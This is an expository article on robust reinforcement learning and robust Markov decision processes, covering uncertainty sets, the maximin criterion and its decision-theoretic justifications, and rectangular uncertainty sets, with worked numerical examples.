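# Robust reinforcement learning under model uncertainty: rectangular uncertainty sets and the assumption of an adversarial nature

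## Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated decisions in an environment that responds partly by chance. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the model to operations research in the late 1940s and 1950s, where a typical use was managing inventories. It now also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from experience how to act. The standard theory assumes that the decision maker knows the probability of each outcome of each action. In practice these probabilities have to be estimated, and the estimates contain some error. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single estimate with a set of candidates, and the decision maker looks for the plan that does best under the least favourable candidate. Robust reinforcement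 learning is the study of how to find such plans, either from a given model or from data.

### States, actions and values

In each period, the decision maker, or agent, is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions. It then collects a reward and moves at random to a next state. The transition kernel $P$ is the table of probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. It has one row for each pair of state and action, and the entries of each row sum to one. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the agent's current state and action, not on how it got there.

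One example is a machine with two states, working and broken. Each period its owner runs it, a working machine earns 1, then breaks down at the end of the period with probability $q$. A broken machine earns 0 forever. The only unknown in the transition kernel is $q$.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state, while a history-dependent policy can also use all past states and actions. Either kind may be deterministic, selecting one action, or randomised, drawing an action according to assigned probabilities. Simpler policies are easier to store and justify. Grand-Clément mentions medical treatment, where it would be awkward to explain that the choice came from a random number generator.

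To compare policies one needs a single number for each, and the usual one is the expected discounted return:

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward, and the expectation is over the paths that $\pi$ and $P$ generate. The discount factor $\gamma\in[0,1)$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one period from now and about 0.35 if it comes ten periods from now. The quantity $1-\gamma$ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process stops in each period. The value function $v(s)$ is the expected discounted return from starting state $s$.

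When the kernel is known, the best achievable values solve the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big]\quad\text{for every state } s$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state, under the best action. The unknown $v$ appears on both sides, but the equation can be solved by starting with any guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new guess and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with a discount of 0.9, about 44 rounds reduce it to below one per cent of its initial value. An optimal policy then takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum.

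That policy is stationary and deterministic, and it is optimal from every starting state. The agent gains nothing by using memory or choosing actions at random because, given the values of the next states, the equation for state $s$ involves only the action in $s$ and the transition probabilities out of $s$. The problem of choosing an infinite sequence of decisions therefore reduces to one maximisation over actions in each state.

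### What an error in the kernel does

Suppose the owner runs the machine until it breaks. Its value while working satisfies $v=1+0.9(1-q)v$, because a broken machine is worth nothing, and therefore

$$v=\frac{1}{0.1+0.9\,q}$$

Running the machine is worth 5.26 if the breakdown chance is 0.1 and 2.70 if it is 0.3. If a buyer offers 4 for the working machine, an owner who believes the chance is 0.1 will refuse for as long as the offer stands, which is optimal under that belief by the Bellman equation. But if the true chance is 0.3, this policy is worth only 2.70, while an immediate sale would have brought 4.

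This mistake is easy to make. The 0.1 might come from a log of ten operating periods on similar machines, with one breakdown. If the true rate were 0.3, ten periods would still produce at most one breakdown about 15 per cent of the time.

The damage grows through repetition. Over a single period the two estimates differ by 0.2 in the chance that the machine survives. Over ten periods the survival chances are 0.35 and 0.03, since the owner's prospects depend on the same number multiplied by itself ten times. The general case works the same way. For a stationary policy, let $L$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, and $\bar r$ the expected one-period rewards. The value function is then

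$$v=\bar r+\gamma L\bar r+\gamma^2L^2\bar r+\dots=(I-\gamma L)^{-1}\,\bar r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The powers of $L$ contain products of transition probabilities, and the inverse depends on the individual entries in a complicated way. Grand-Clément draws the practical conclusion: a policy that performs well for the estimated kernel carries no assurance of performing well for another one, even one close by.

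Most of the founding papers open with the concern that a policy computed from estimated transition probabilities may perform poorly under the true ones. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) observed that practitioners ignored the statistical errors in their estimates and computed the optimal policy as if the estimates were exact, risking a serious loss in performance. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, called the solutions of ordinary decision processes "of limited practical use" for this reason. These statements are motivation, and the actual loss varies with the problem. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, Mastin and Jaillet assume a limit on how far each estimated distribution lies from the true one, trace the errors backwards through the computation of the values, and derive an upper bound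 on the reward that the agent forgoes.

Short records are one of several sources of error. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) point out in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* that the kernel sometimes comes from a simplified theory of the system. Fitting the simplified model to more data will not remove the discrepancy between it and the system. In the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) add a case from formal verification, the branch of computer science that tries to prove properties of systems. In that field the full model can be too large to build, so engineers sample from it, which introduces sampling error.

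### The robust problem

The remedy begins with an admission of how much is unknown. Call the single best estimate $\hat P$ the nominal model. Around it, or by some other route, the modeller marks out an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, which contains every transition kernel that the agent treats as possible. A simple choice admits each kernel whose entries all lie within some distance $\epsilon$ of the estimate:

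$$\mathcal{P}=\big\{P:\ |P(s,a,s')-\hat P(s,a,s')|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for all } s,a,s'\big\}$$

The modeller can also give each entry its own $\epsilon$, with larger values where there are fewer observations. In the machine example, the uncertainty set might contain every kernel with $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3.

The robust problem is then to find the policy whose worst-case return over this set is highest:

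$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P)$$

This is the maximin criterion, and it is easiest to read from the inside out. Fix a policy, find the kernel in $\mathcal{P}$ under which it earns least, and write down that return. Do the same for every other policy and keep the one with the largest entry. The owner of the machine writes 2.70 next to "run until it breaks" and 4 next to "sell now", and sells. (Mathematicians write "sup" and "inf" for "max" and "min" when the extremes might not exist. A worst kernel does exist whenever $\mathcal{P}$ includes its own boundary, and Grand-Clément proves that an optimal policy always exists if the agent may use its history.)

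Researchers call the inner minimum "nature" and describe the whole problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and nature then picks the worst kernel for that policy. The term is a convenience, and the formula does not assume that anyone wants the machine to break. Nature picks only the breakdown probability, and chance then determines the period in which the machine fails. Ho and colleagues describe the resulting agent as neutral towards risk but averse to ambiguity, meaning that it averages over the random outcomes under each kernel and is pessimistic only about which kernel is true.

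Planning for the worst case guarantees that, if the true kernel lies in $\mathcal{P}$, the true return of the chosen policy is at least the minimum that the agent computed. The 2010 working-paper version of *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Wiesemann and colleagues, uses past observations to construct a region that contains the true kernel with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. The policy then achieves its worst-case value or better with at least that confidence. Such a guarantee can still be of little use. For example, an owner who admits every $q$ from 0 to 1 learns only that running the machine will earn at least 1, the income of the first period.

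Memory does not help the agent in the ordinary model, but it can when there is more than one possible kernel. Grand-Clément gives a small example. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and from either the agent returns to the start. The agent does not know which action leads to which state, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the two possible kernels. The best stationary policy is to toss a coin on every visit, which gives a worst-case return of 2.37 at a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, observe which state it reaches, and from then on take the action that leads to the good state. Its expected return is 4.29 under either kernel, close to the 4.74 available to an agent that knew the true kernel from the start. The example relies on nature choosing one kernel and keeping it; if the roles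 of the two actions could change between visits, the agent could not use its first observation to choose its next action.

### Uncertain rewards

Rewards can be uncertain too, and one can put them in a set and take the minimum in the same way. They cause much less trouble. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later occasions discounted. The return is then

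$$R=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,r(s,a,s')$$

With the kernel fixed, the value is linear in the rewards. If the machine earned 0.8 per period instead of 1, its value at a breakdown chance of 0.1 would fall by a fifth, from 5.26 to 4.21. But a change in the kernel alters $P$, and it also alters $\mu$ because it changes how much time the agent spends in each state.

Grand-Clément uses the linearity of the return in the rewards to show that if only the rewards are uncertain and their set is closed and bounded, some stationary policy is optimal. The set needs no other structure, but the optimal policy may have to be randomised and may depend on the starting state. For a finite list of reward scenarios, a linear program finds an optimal policy, which is a routine computation even for large problems. Iyengar assumes the rewards are certain and notes that this loses no generality in his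 model. Most work in the field also fixes the rewards and concentrates on uncertainty in the transition kernel.

### How the field developed

Researchers have studied uncertain transition probabilities for nearly as long as Markov decision processes themselves. Edward Silver wrote his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963), on the subject. According to Grand-Clément, the first paper on robust decision processes was Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973). It gave algorithms for the maximin problem and for the optimistic version, in which the transition kernel is the best one for the agent. It also presented a Bayesian version with a probability distribution over kernels. Papers in the 1990s usually described uncertainty with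 bounds. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, used linear inequalities, which they considered suitable for both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood. Givan, Leach and Dean (1997), in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, put an interval around every transition probability and reward.

The modern theory dates from two 2005 papers, which had circulated in earlier versions for some years. Iyengar adopted the rectangularity condition from economics, roughly that nature's choice in one place does not restrict its choices elsewhere, and proved that under it the Bellman equation has a robust counterpart. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, derived the same kind of recursion. Their conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision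 Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, argues that intervals can represent statistical error very poorly and lead to overcautious policies. It proposes sets based on likelihood, for which the robust problem takes hardly more computation than the ordinary one. In 2013, Wiesemann and colleagues extended the theory to sets in which the uncertainties about different actions in the same state are linked, and showed how hard the problem becomes for sets with no structure. The theory has since been applied to medical decisions, hospital management and energy systems, and Ho and colleagues list an application to interdicting a nuclear weapons project.

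## Why the analysis assumes a hostile nature

An agent that follows the maximin criterion plans as if nature always picked the worst kernel, but in most applications the environment does not work against the agent. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone flying in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on how the drone steers, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative.

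Almost nobody who uses the criterion believes that the environment is malicious. The minimum expresses a weaker requirement, that a guarantee must hold for every kernel in the uncertainty set. For any policy $\pi$ and any number $c$,

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P)\ge c\quad\text{exactly when}\quad R(\pi,P)\ge c\ \text{ for every }P\in\mathcal{P}$$

The right-hand side contains no opponent. The worst wind may differ from one flight plan to another, but this does not matter because each plan gets its own lower bound. Economists who study robust control treat the opponent the same way. Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* quotes Hansen and colleagues (2006), who describe nature's malevolence as the decision maker's "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules".

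An agent that has a lower bound for every policy must still choose a policy. Researchers have given several quite different reasons for choosing the one with the highest bound.

### A choice on which the rules disagree

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0.4 or a risky one with a reward of 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The risky action's expected reward is $p$, which is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.9.

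| Rule | Safe action | Risky action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin: highest worst-case payoff | 0.4 | 0.3 | safe |
| Minimax regret: smallest worst-case regret | 0.5 | 0.1 | risky |
| Bayesian averaging: highest mean under a uniform prior | 0.4 | 0.6 | risky |

Regret is the difference between the best payoff achievable if $p$ were known and the payoff received. The safe action has a regret of 0.5 if $p$ is 0.9, and the risky action has a regret of 0.1 if $p$ is 0.3. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) extends this definition to decision processes, where a policy's regret under a given model is the optimal value for that model minus the policy's value under it. The Bayesian rule needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, to average the payoffs.

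Maximin depends only on the lower end of the interval. It would select the safe action if $p$ could lie anywhere from 0.39 to 1, and the risky one if $p$ lay between 0.41 and 0.42. Minimax regret takes both ends into account. An agent that may randomise can reduce its maximum regret further by taking the risky action with probability 5/6, which limits the expected shortfall to about 0.083 at either end.

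Manski (2019) compares the three rules in *Econometrics for Decision Making*. Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should avoid a dominated action, meaning one for which some alternative does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Neither action dominates the other here, and Manski sees no clearly best way to choose in such cases.

### A bound that holds with known probability

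The usual argument for maximin in decision processes is the statistical guarantee from the previous section, for a set $\mathcal{P}$ that contains the true kernel with probability at least $1-\delta$. Grand-Clément sets the proof as an exercise, and it takes two lines. Write $P^0$ for the true kernel, $\pi^{\mathcal{P}}$ for the maximin policy and $z^\star$ for its worst-case value. Whenever $\mathcal{P}$ contains $P^0$,

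$$R(\pi^{\mathcal{P}},P^0)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi^{\mathcal{P}},P)\ =\ z^\star$$

so the bound holds at least as often as the set contains the true kernel:

$$\Pr\big(R(\pi^{\mathcal{P}},P^0)\ge z^\star\big)\ \ge\ \Pr(P^0\in\mathcal{P})\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the data that the agent might have collected, and the true kernel is fixed. The argument needs no assumption about the shape of the set. It also holds for a policy found by searching, because the bounds for all policies are valid at once whenever the set contains $P^0$. An agent that ranks policies by their estimated values lacks this guarantee, because the policy with the highest estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

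The inequality holds in only one direction, because the return can exceed $z^\star$ even when the set does not contain the true kernel. This happens, for instance, when a machine breaks down less often than any kernel in the set allows. The bound therefore often holds with more than the stated probability, and the guaranteed value is lower than it needs to be. A rectangular set makes the guarantee more conservative still, because it lets nature choose unfavorable transition probabilities in many states at once.

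A percentile criterion targets the guarantee more directly. The agent fixes a probability, say 90 per cent, and picks the policy with the highest expected return that can be guaranteed with that probability. This requires a prior over kernels. With a uniform prior on $p$, the expected payoff of the risky action is at least 0.36 with probability 90 per cent and at least 0.42 with probability 80 per cent. The agent therefore takes the safe action at the 90 per cent level and the risky one at 80. The unfavourable kernels that this agent disregards differ from policy to policy, whereas a robust agent fixes one set of kernels in advance for all policies. If that set has a prior probability of 90 per cent, the worst-case value over it can never exceed the percentile value at the 90 per cent level, and may be much lower.

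Much then depends on where the modeller sets the boundary of the uncertainty set. Suppose the risky action has succeeded in 15 of 25 trials. The usual normal approximation gives a lower confidence limit for $p$ of about 0.44 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.37 at 99 per cent. Maximin recommends the risky action at the 95 per cent level and the safe action at the 99 per cent level. Every agent has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong, and $\delta$ makes that decision explicit. Within the set, however, maximin ignores likelihood, so a barely credible value of $p$ counts as much as the best estimate.

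### Deciding without a prior

A Bayesian would weigh the values of $p$ by their probabilities. The classical argument for planning against the worst case concerns agents who have no such probabilities. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) applied theorems about zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, to the statistician's problem of turning data into decisions. He showed that minimax solutions, decision rules whose largest expected loss is as small as possible, exist under rather weak conditions. Minimax is the same as maximin if losses are counted as negative utility. In his 1950 book of the same title, Wald wrote that "a minimax solution seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it.

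Manski observes that Bayesians have long struggled to say how to specify a prior and have not agreed on a default, although the choice affects decisions. Even with a uniform prior, the decision can depend on which quantity is assumed to be uniformly distributed. Take the machine from the previous section, with a breakdown chance $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and a standing offer of 4, and compare selling at once with running the machine until it breaks. With a uniform prior on $q$, running the machine has an expected value of 3.70, so the owner sells. But the machine can equally well be described by its expected lifetime $1/q$, which lies between 3.3 and 10 periods. With a uniform prior on the lifetime, the expected value is 4.17, so the owner keeps the machine.

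Without a prior, an agent can also use criteria other than maximin. Manski shares Wald's concern about priors but has mainly judged decision rules by their largest regret, the furthest a rule can fall short of the optimum. Wald's remark is a reason to avoid averaging, but it doesn't determine which worst case the agent should consider.

A drawback of regret is that it can depend on options the agent does not take. Adding a third action that pays $1.8-2p$, which is 1.2 at $p=0.3$ and 0 at $p=0.9$, makes the largest regret 0.8 for the safe action and 0.9 for each of the other two. An agent that must pick one action without randomizing then switches from the risky action to the safe one, even though it does not take the new action. Under maximin, an extra option changes the choice only if the agent takes it.

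### Axioms for the worst case

Economists later derived the rule from conditions on preferences. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, journal article 1989) begins with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A subject can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn and wins $100 for a correct guess. The typical subject does not care which colour to bet on but prefers to bet on urn A.

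No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these choices. Someone who is indifferent between the colours would have to set it at one half, which would make urn B as good as urn A. The choices are consistent with a set of probabilities, however. Someone who thinks the share of black balls could be anything from 25 to 75 per cent, and who judges each bet by its lowest expected payoff, will value a bet on urn B at $25 and a bet on urn A at $50.

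Gilboa and Schmeidler consider an agent that ranks "acts", where an act assigns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes, to each state of the world. They prove that the ranking satisfies five axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions over states such that

$$f\succeq g\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\min_{Q\in C}\mathbb{E}_Q[u(f)]\ \ge\ \min_{Q\in C}\mathbb{E}_Q[u(g)]$$

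where $f\succeq g$ means that the agent likes $f$ at least as much as $g$. Three of the axioms are common in decision theory: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for acts that are better in every state. Certainty-independence is new. If the agent prefers $f$ to $g$, it must still do so after a coin toss replaces both, with the same probability, by the same sure outcome or fixed lottery. The classical independence axiom demands this for a replacement by any third act at all. The remaining axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if the agent likes $f$ and $g$ equally, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

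A Bayesian critic rejects uncertainty aversion wherever it makes a mixture of two equally preferred options strictly better than either one. Under classical independence, an agent that is indifferent between $f$ and $g$ must also be indifferent between $g$ and a half-and-half mixture of the two, so mixing never helps. Gilboa and Schmeidler reply that this ignores hedging. In urn B, an even mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, while the chance of winning either bet alone depends on the unknown proportion of red to black.

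Accepting all five axioms does little to settle how cautious an agent should be. The set $C$ is derived from the agent's own preferences, and if it has only one member, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest also reading $C$ as the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, in which case the axioms support Wald's rule. But the theorem does not show that a 95 per cent confidence region is the right choice of $C$.

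### Risk aversion as a worst case

An agent may have reason to compute a worst case even when it knows the kernel exactly. A risk measure gives a random return a single score, and mathematicians call the measure coherent if it meets four conditions. A return that is never lower gets a score that is no lower; adding a sure amount adds that amount to the score; doubling the return doubles the score, and likewise for other factors; and a blend of two returns scores at least the corresponding average of their scores. When the number of outcomes is finite, as Grand-Clément explains, every coherent measure $\rho$ is a worst-case expectation over some closed, convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

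$$\rho(X)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[X]$$

The conditional value-at-risk, for example, is the average over the worst fraction $\lambda$ of outcomes. Suppose a return is 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, and let $\lambda=0.2$. Half of the worst fifth consists of zeros, so the conditional value-at-risk is 0.5. The corresponding set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than $1/\lambda=5$ times its original probability. Nature minimizes the expectation over this set by raising the probability of 0 from 0.1 to 0.5, which also gives 0.5. The ordinary expectation is coherent too, and its set contains only the original distribution.

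The correspondence is less convenient over several periods. If the agent applies the measure once, to its total return, the resulting set links nature's choices across periods and states, which generally makes the problem hard to solve. If the agent applies the measure afresh in each period, to the reward plus the value of the next state, the result is a robust decision process in which nature chooses separately for each state and action. This problem is tractable, but the score depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. Suppose the agent receives 1 if it survives two periods, with a survival chance of 0.9 in each, and the measure is the average over the worst fifth of outcomes. Applied once to the total return, which is 1 with probability 0.81, the measure gives 0.05. Applied in each period, it halves the value each time and gives 0.25. Grand-Clément reports that, under fairly general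 assumptions, the only coherent measures without this dependence on timing are the plain expectation and the worst possible outcome. Risk aversion therefore justifies the step-by-step worst case only for an agent that accepts a score that depends on timing in this way.

A relative of these measures answers the complaint that maximin neglects likelihood. It drops the condition that doubling a return doubles its score and replaces the hard edge of the set with a penalty. In the form that Lanzani takes from Hansen and Sargent, the agent has a benchmark distribution $q$ and values an action with payoff $u$ at

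$$\min_{p}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{p}[u]+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,D(p\,\|\,q)\Big\}$$

where the relative entropy $D$ measures how far $p$ departs from $q$, and $\lambda$ is now a parameter that makes the agent more cautious as it grows. Nature may pick any distribution but has to pay for implausible ones. If the benchmark gives the risky action a success probability of 0.6, the action scores 0.48 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.37 at $\lambda=2$, against 0.4 for the safe one. The choice still turns on a number that somebody has to pick, although a small change in that number no longer admits or excludes a model altogether.

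The penalty also breaks certainty-independence. If a coin toss gives the agent with $\lambda=2$ the action of its choice on heads and nothing on tails, the risky action now scores 0.24 and the safe one 0.20. The agent's preference reverses because the toss halves the stakes without halving the penalty.

### Opponents and changed environments

In a zero-sum game, the agent faces a real opponent, and the worst case is a forecast of what a competent opponent will do. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that optimal performance in such games follows almost trivially for a pessimistic agent, since it already imagines itself playing one. Most rivals, though, have their own aims. A competing firm wants profit and will sometimes act in ways that help the agent. The maximin value is still a valid lower bound in that case, but the agent misses gains it could have made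 with a better forecast.

In reinforcement learning, the adversary more often represents change. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that may learn in a simulator and then work in a real system that behaves differently, either because the simulator was inaccurate or because conditions have since changed. Their adversary represents these possible but unknown differences, and they treat what it may observe as a further modelling choice.

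The statistical guarantee does not apply to this reason. A confidence region computed from training data covers the training kernel with probability $1-\delta$, but no amount of that data shows how far the deployment kernel is from the training kernel. The modeller therefore has to choose the size of the uncertainty set by judgement. According to Wang and colleagues, a weak adversary misses changes that the agent could meet, while an overly strong one makes the agent impractically cautious by forcing it to prepare for unrealistic scenarios.

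An uncertainty set that is too large can also make the maximin criterion uninformative. Abate and colleagues construct a process in which the agent starts in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per period, from which it falls back with probability one half. One action gets it there with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0, so neither action works and every policy has a value of 0. Maximin therefore permits the weaker action, although the stronger one is better for every positive $\xi$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi=0.25$, always taking the stronger action is worth 4.50 from the start, against 2.90 for the weaker.

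Their remedy is to require a maximin-optimal policy that is also undominated, meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every kernel and better under some. Such a policy always exists in their setting, where nature chooses independently across states, and finding it takes only a little more computation than the standard method. This requirement prevents a needless mistake on the drone's calm days, but it only selects among policies that are already maximin-optimal. In the earlier example, the safe action is the only maximin choice, so the agent would still decline a risky action whose $p$ might be 0.9.

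### When no model in the class is true

Kosoy's own reason for adopting the worst case is that an agent can only work with hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent itself. The real world, which contains the agent and perhaps others who are predicting the agent, is more complex than that, so the true environment lies outside any class of exact models the agent could hold.

A prior over the class does not solve the problem, because averaging computable models produces another computable model, with a definite probability for everything that could happen. A Bayesian agent is therefore in effect certain that the world is simple. A set of distributions can leave some features of the world unspecified. In Kosoy's illustration, the world is an infinite sequence of bits, and one hypothesis is that every second bit is 0. The matching set contains all distributions with that property,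 including ones in which the other bits follow a pattern that no computer could generate. An agent that maximises its worst case over this set has a guarantee that depends only on the zeros. Kosoy and Alex Appel built their theory of infra-Bayesianism on hypotheses of this kind.

Lanzani shows that a Bayesian who fully trusts a set of wrong models can earn less on average, even in the long run, than a safe action would have guaranteed. But an uncertainty set can also be wrong, and its guarantee no longer holds if some of the supposed zeros are ones. Manski generally advises judging any model-based rule by how it performs in every state of the world one considers possible, including those the model leaves out. Maximin over a set of Markov kernels has not passed that test if the real process might depend on its past. Using a set makes it easier to include the truth, since the agent has to be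 right only about the properties it asserts, but the worst-case guarantee becomes weaker as the agent asserts fewer properties.

Lanzani proposes letting caution depend on the evidence. His agent holds several models, applies the entropy penalty to each, and becomes less cautious as the models explain past observations better. An agent that is too lenient towards its models ends up behaving like a Bayesian. One that treats every early failure as strong evidence against them moves towards maximin over all distributions that give impossible outcomes zero probability. An agent that tests its models by likelihood ratios falls between these two. Lanzani proves that only this rule both secures the safe payoff when the models are wrong and, when one of them is right, adds no loss beyond those that ordinary learning can already cause.

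## What makes an uncertainty set rectangular

The worst case depends on the range of each transition probability and on which combinations of probabilities nature may choose. Rectangularity is a condition on these combinations. It requires that nature's choice in one state not limit its choices in the others.

### One urn or two

Take an urn with red and black balls in an unknown proportion, as in Ellsberg's experiment. The agent draws a ball and wins 1 if it is red. If it is black, the agent puts it back and draws again, and this time wins 1 if the ball is black. Let $p$ be the share of red balls, and suppose the agent knows only that $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The first try succeeds with chance $p$ and the second with chance $1-p$, so the overall chance of winning is

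$$p+(1-p)(1-p)=1-p+p^2$$

This is lowest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.75, and it rises to 0.91 at both ends of the range. An urn with few red balls is bad for the first try but good for the second, so no urn is bad for both.

Now let the second draw come from a different urn. Write $x$ for the share of red balls in the first urn and $y$ for the share in the second, each between 0.1 and 0.9. The chance of winning becomes

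$$x+(1-x)(1-y)=1-y(1-x)$$

Nature can set $x=0.1$ and $y=0.9$, which makes both tries hard and brings the chance down to 0.19.

Suppose someone offers the agent a sure 0.5 instead of the game. Under the maximin criterion, an agent facing one urn declines and an agent facing two urns accepts. They make the same choices for any sure offer between 0.19 and 0.75. Yet both agents have the same information about each try taken alone, which is that it succeeds with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

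As a decision process, the game has one state for each try, and the pair $(x,y)$ describes everything unknown about the transition kernel. With two urns, the uncertainty set is a square, which is rectangular. With one urn, the set is not rectangular because it contains only the square's diagonal, where $x=y$.

### The two definitions

Let $\Delta(\mathcal{S})$ be the set of all probability distributions over the next state. An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if it has the form

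$$\mathcal{P}=\underset{(s,a)}{\times}\ \mathcal{P}_{sa},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{sa}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S})$$

The cross stands for the Cartesian product. For each pair of state and action, nature can choose any distribution in $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$, and every combination of these choices gives a kernel in the set. According to Ho and colleagues, much of the theory and many of the applications have focused on sets of this form.

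An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if

$$\mathcal{P}=\underset{s}{\times}\ \mathcal{P}_{s},\qquad \mathcal{P}_{s}\subseteq\Delta(\mathcal{S})^{\mathcal{A}}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. There is now one menu per state, and each item on it is a bundle with a distribution for every action. Nature chooses a bundle in each state without regard to the other states. It may not, however, take the distribution for one action from one bundle and the distribution for another action from a different bundle.

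Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the reverse does not hold. In the earlier example, the agent does not know which of two actions leads to the good state. The uncertainty set contains two kernels that differ only in the starting state, so it is s-rectangular. It is not sa-rectangular, because the destination of one action determines the destination of the other. Without this link, nature could send both actions to the bad state, and every policy would earn 0.

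The ideas predate the terms. Grand-Clément notes that Satia and Lave used sa-rectangular sets in 1973, while the name "s-rectangular" comes from the 2013 paper by Wiesemann and colleagues. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, trace the s-rectangular condition to the economists Epstein and Schneider (2003), who applied it to probability measures over whole histories.

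### The swap test

There is an equivalent definition that is often easier to check. Take any two kernels in the set. Use the first in some of the states and the second in all the others. If the result is always in the set, for every pair of kernels and every way of dividing up the states, the set is s-rectangular. In symbols, for all $P^1,P^2\in\mathcal{P}$ and every function $f$ that assigns a 1 or a 2 to each state, the kernel with the rows

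$$P^3(s,\cdot)=P^{f(s)}(s,\cdot)$$

must belong to $\mathcal{P}$. Grand-Clément sets the equivalence as an exercise. A Cartesian product clearly passes the test, since any selection from the menus is allowed. For the other direction, suppose a set passes, and pick for each state the rows of some kernel in the set, possibly a different kernel each time. Start with the kernel picked for the first state, replace its rows in the second state with those picked there, then do the same in the third state, and so on. Each step is a swap between two members of the set, so the kernel never leaves it, and after finitely many steps it has the chosen rows everywhere. The set therefore contains every combination of its rows, which makes it a product. Swapping individual state-action pairs instead of whole states gives the test for sa-rectangularity.

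The one-urn game's uncertainty set is not rectangular. It contains the kernels $(0.1,0.1)$ and $(0.9,0.9)$, but not $(0.1,0.9)$, which takes the first try from one kernel and the second try from the other. That combination would require one urn to hold two different shares of red balls.

Grand-Clément suggests checking for rectangularity by drawing the model as a graph. In a rectangular model, no unknown parameter appears on the arrows out of two different states, and no constraint connects the parameters of different states. He also points out that the agent's set of stationary policies always has this structure, because following one stationary policy in some states and another in the rest is itself a stationary policy. A rectangular set gives nature the same freedom to combine choices across states, and much of the theory's computational convenience comes from this symmetry.

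### Convexity, independence and the Markov property

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The diagonal in the one-urn game is convex but not rectangular. The reverse case is just as easy to construct. Grand-Clément takes a process with two states and a single action, and describes each kernel by the two probabilities of moving to the first state, one from each state. The set

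$$\{(0,0),\,(0,1),\,(1,0),\,(1,1)\}$$

consists of the four corners of a square. It passes the swap test, but it is not convex, because it has no points between the corners.

Adding the centre $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ makes the set non-rectangular, because swapping coordinates between $(0,0)$ and the centre gives $(0,\tfrac12)$, which is not in the set. But the convex hull of the five points (the smallest convex set that contains them) is the full square, which is rectangular. Some corner is always at least as bad for the agent as the centre, so adding the centre does not change the worst case.

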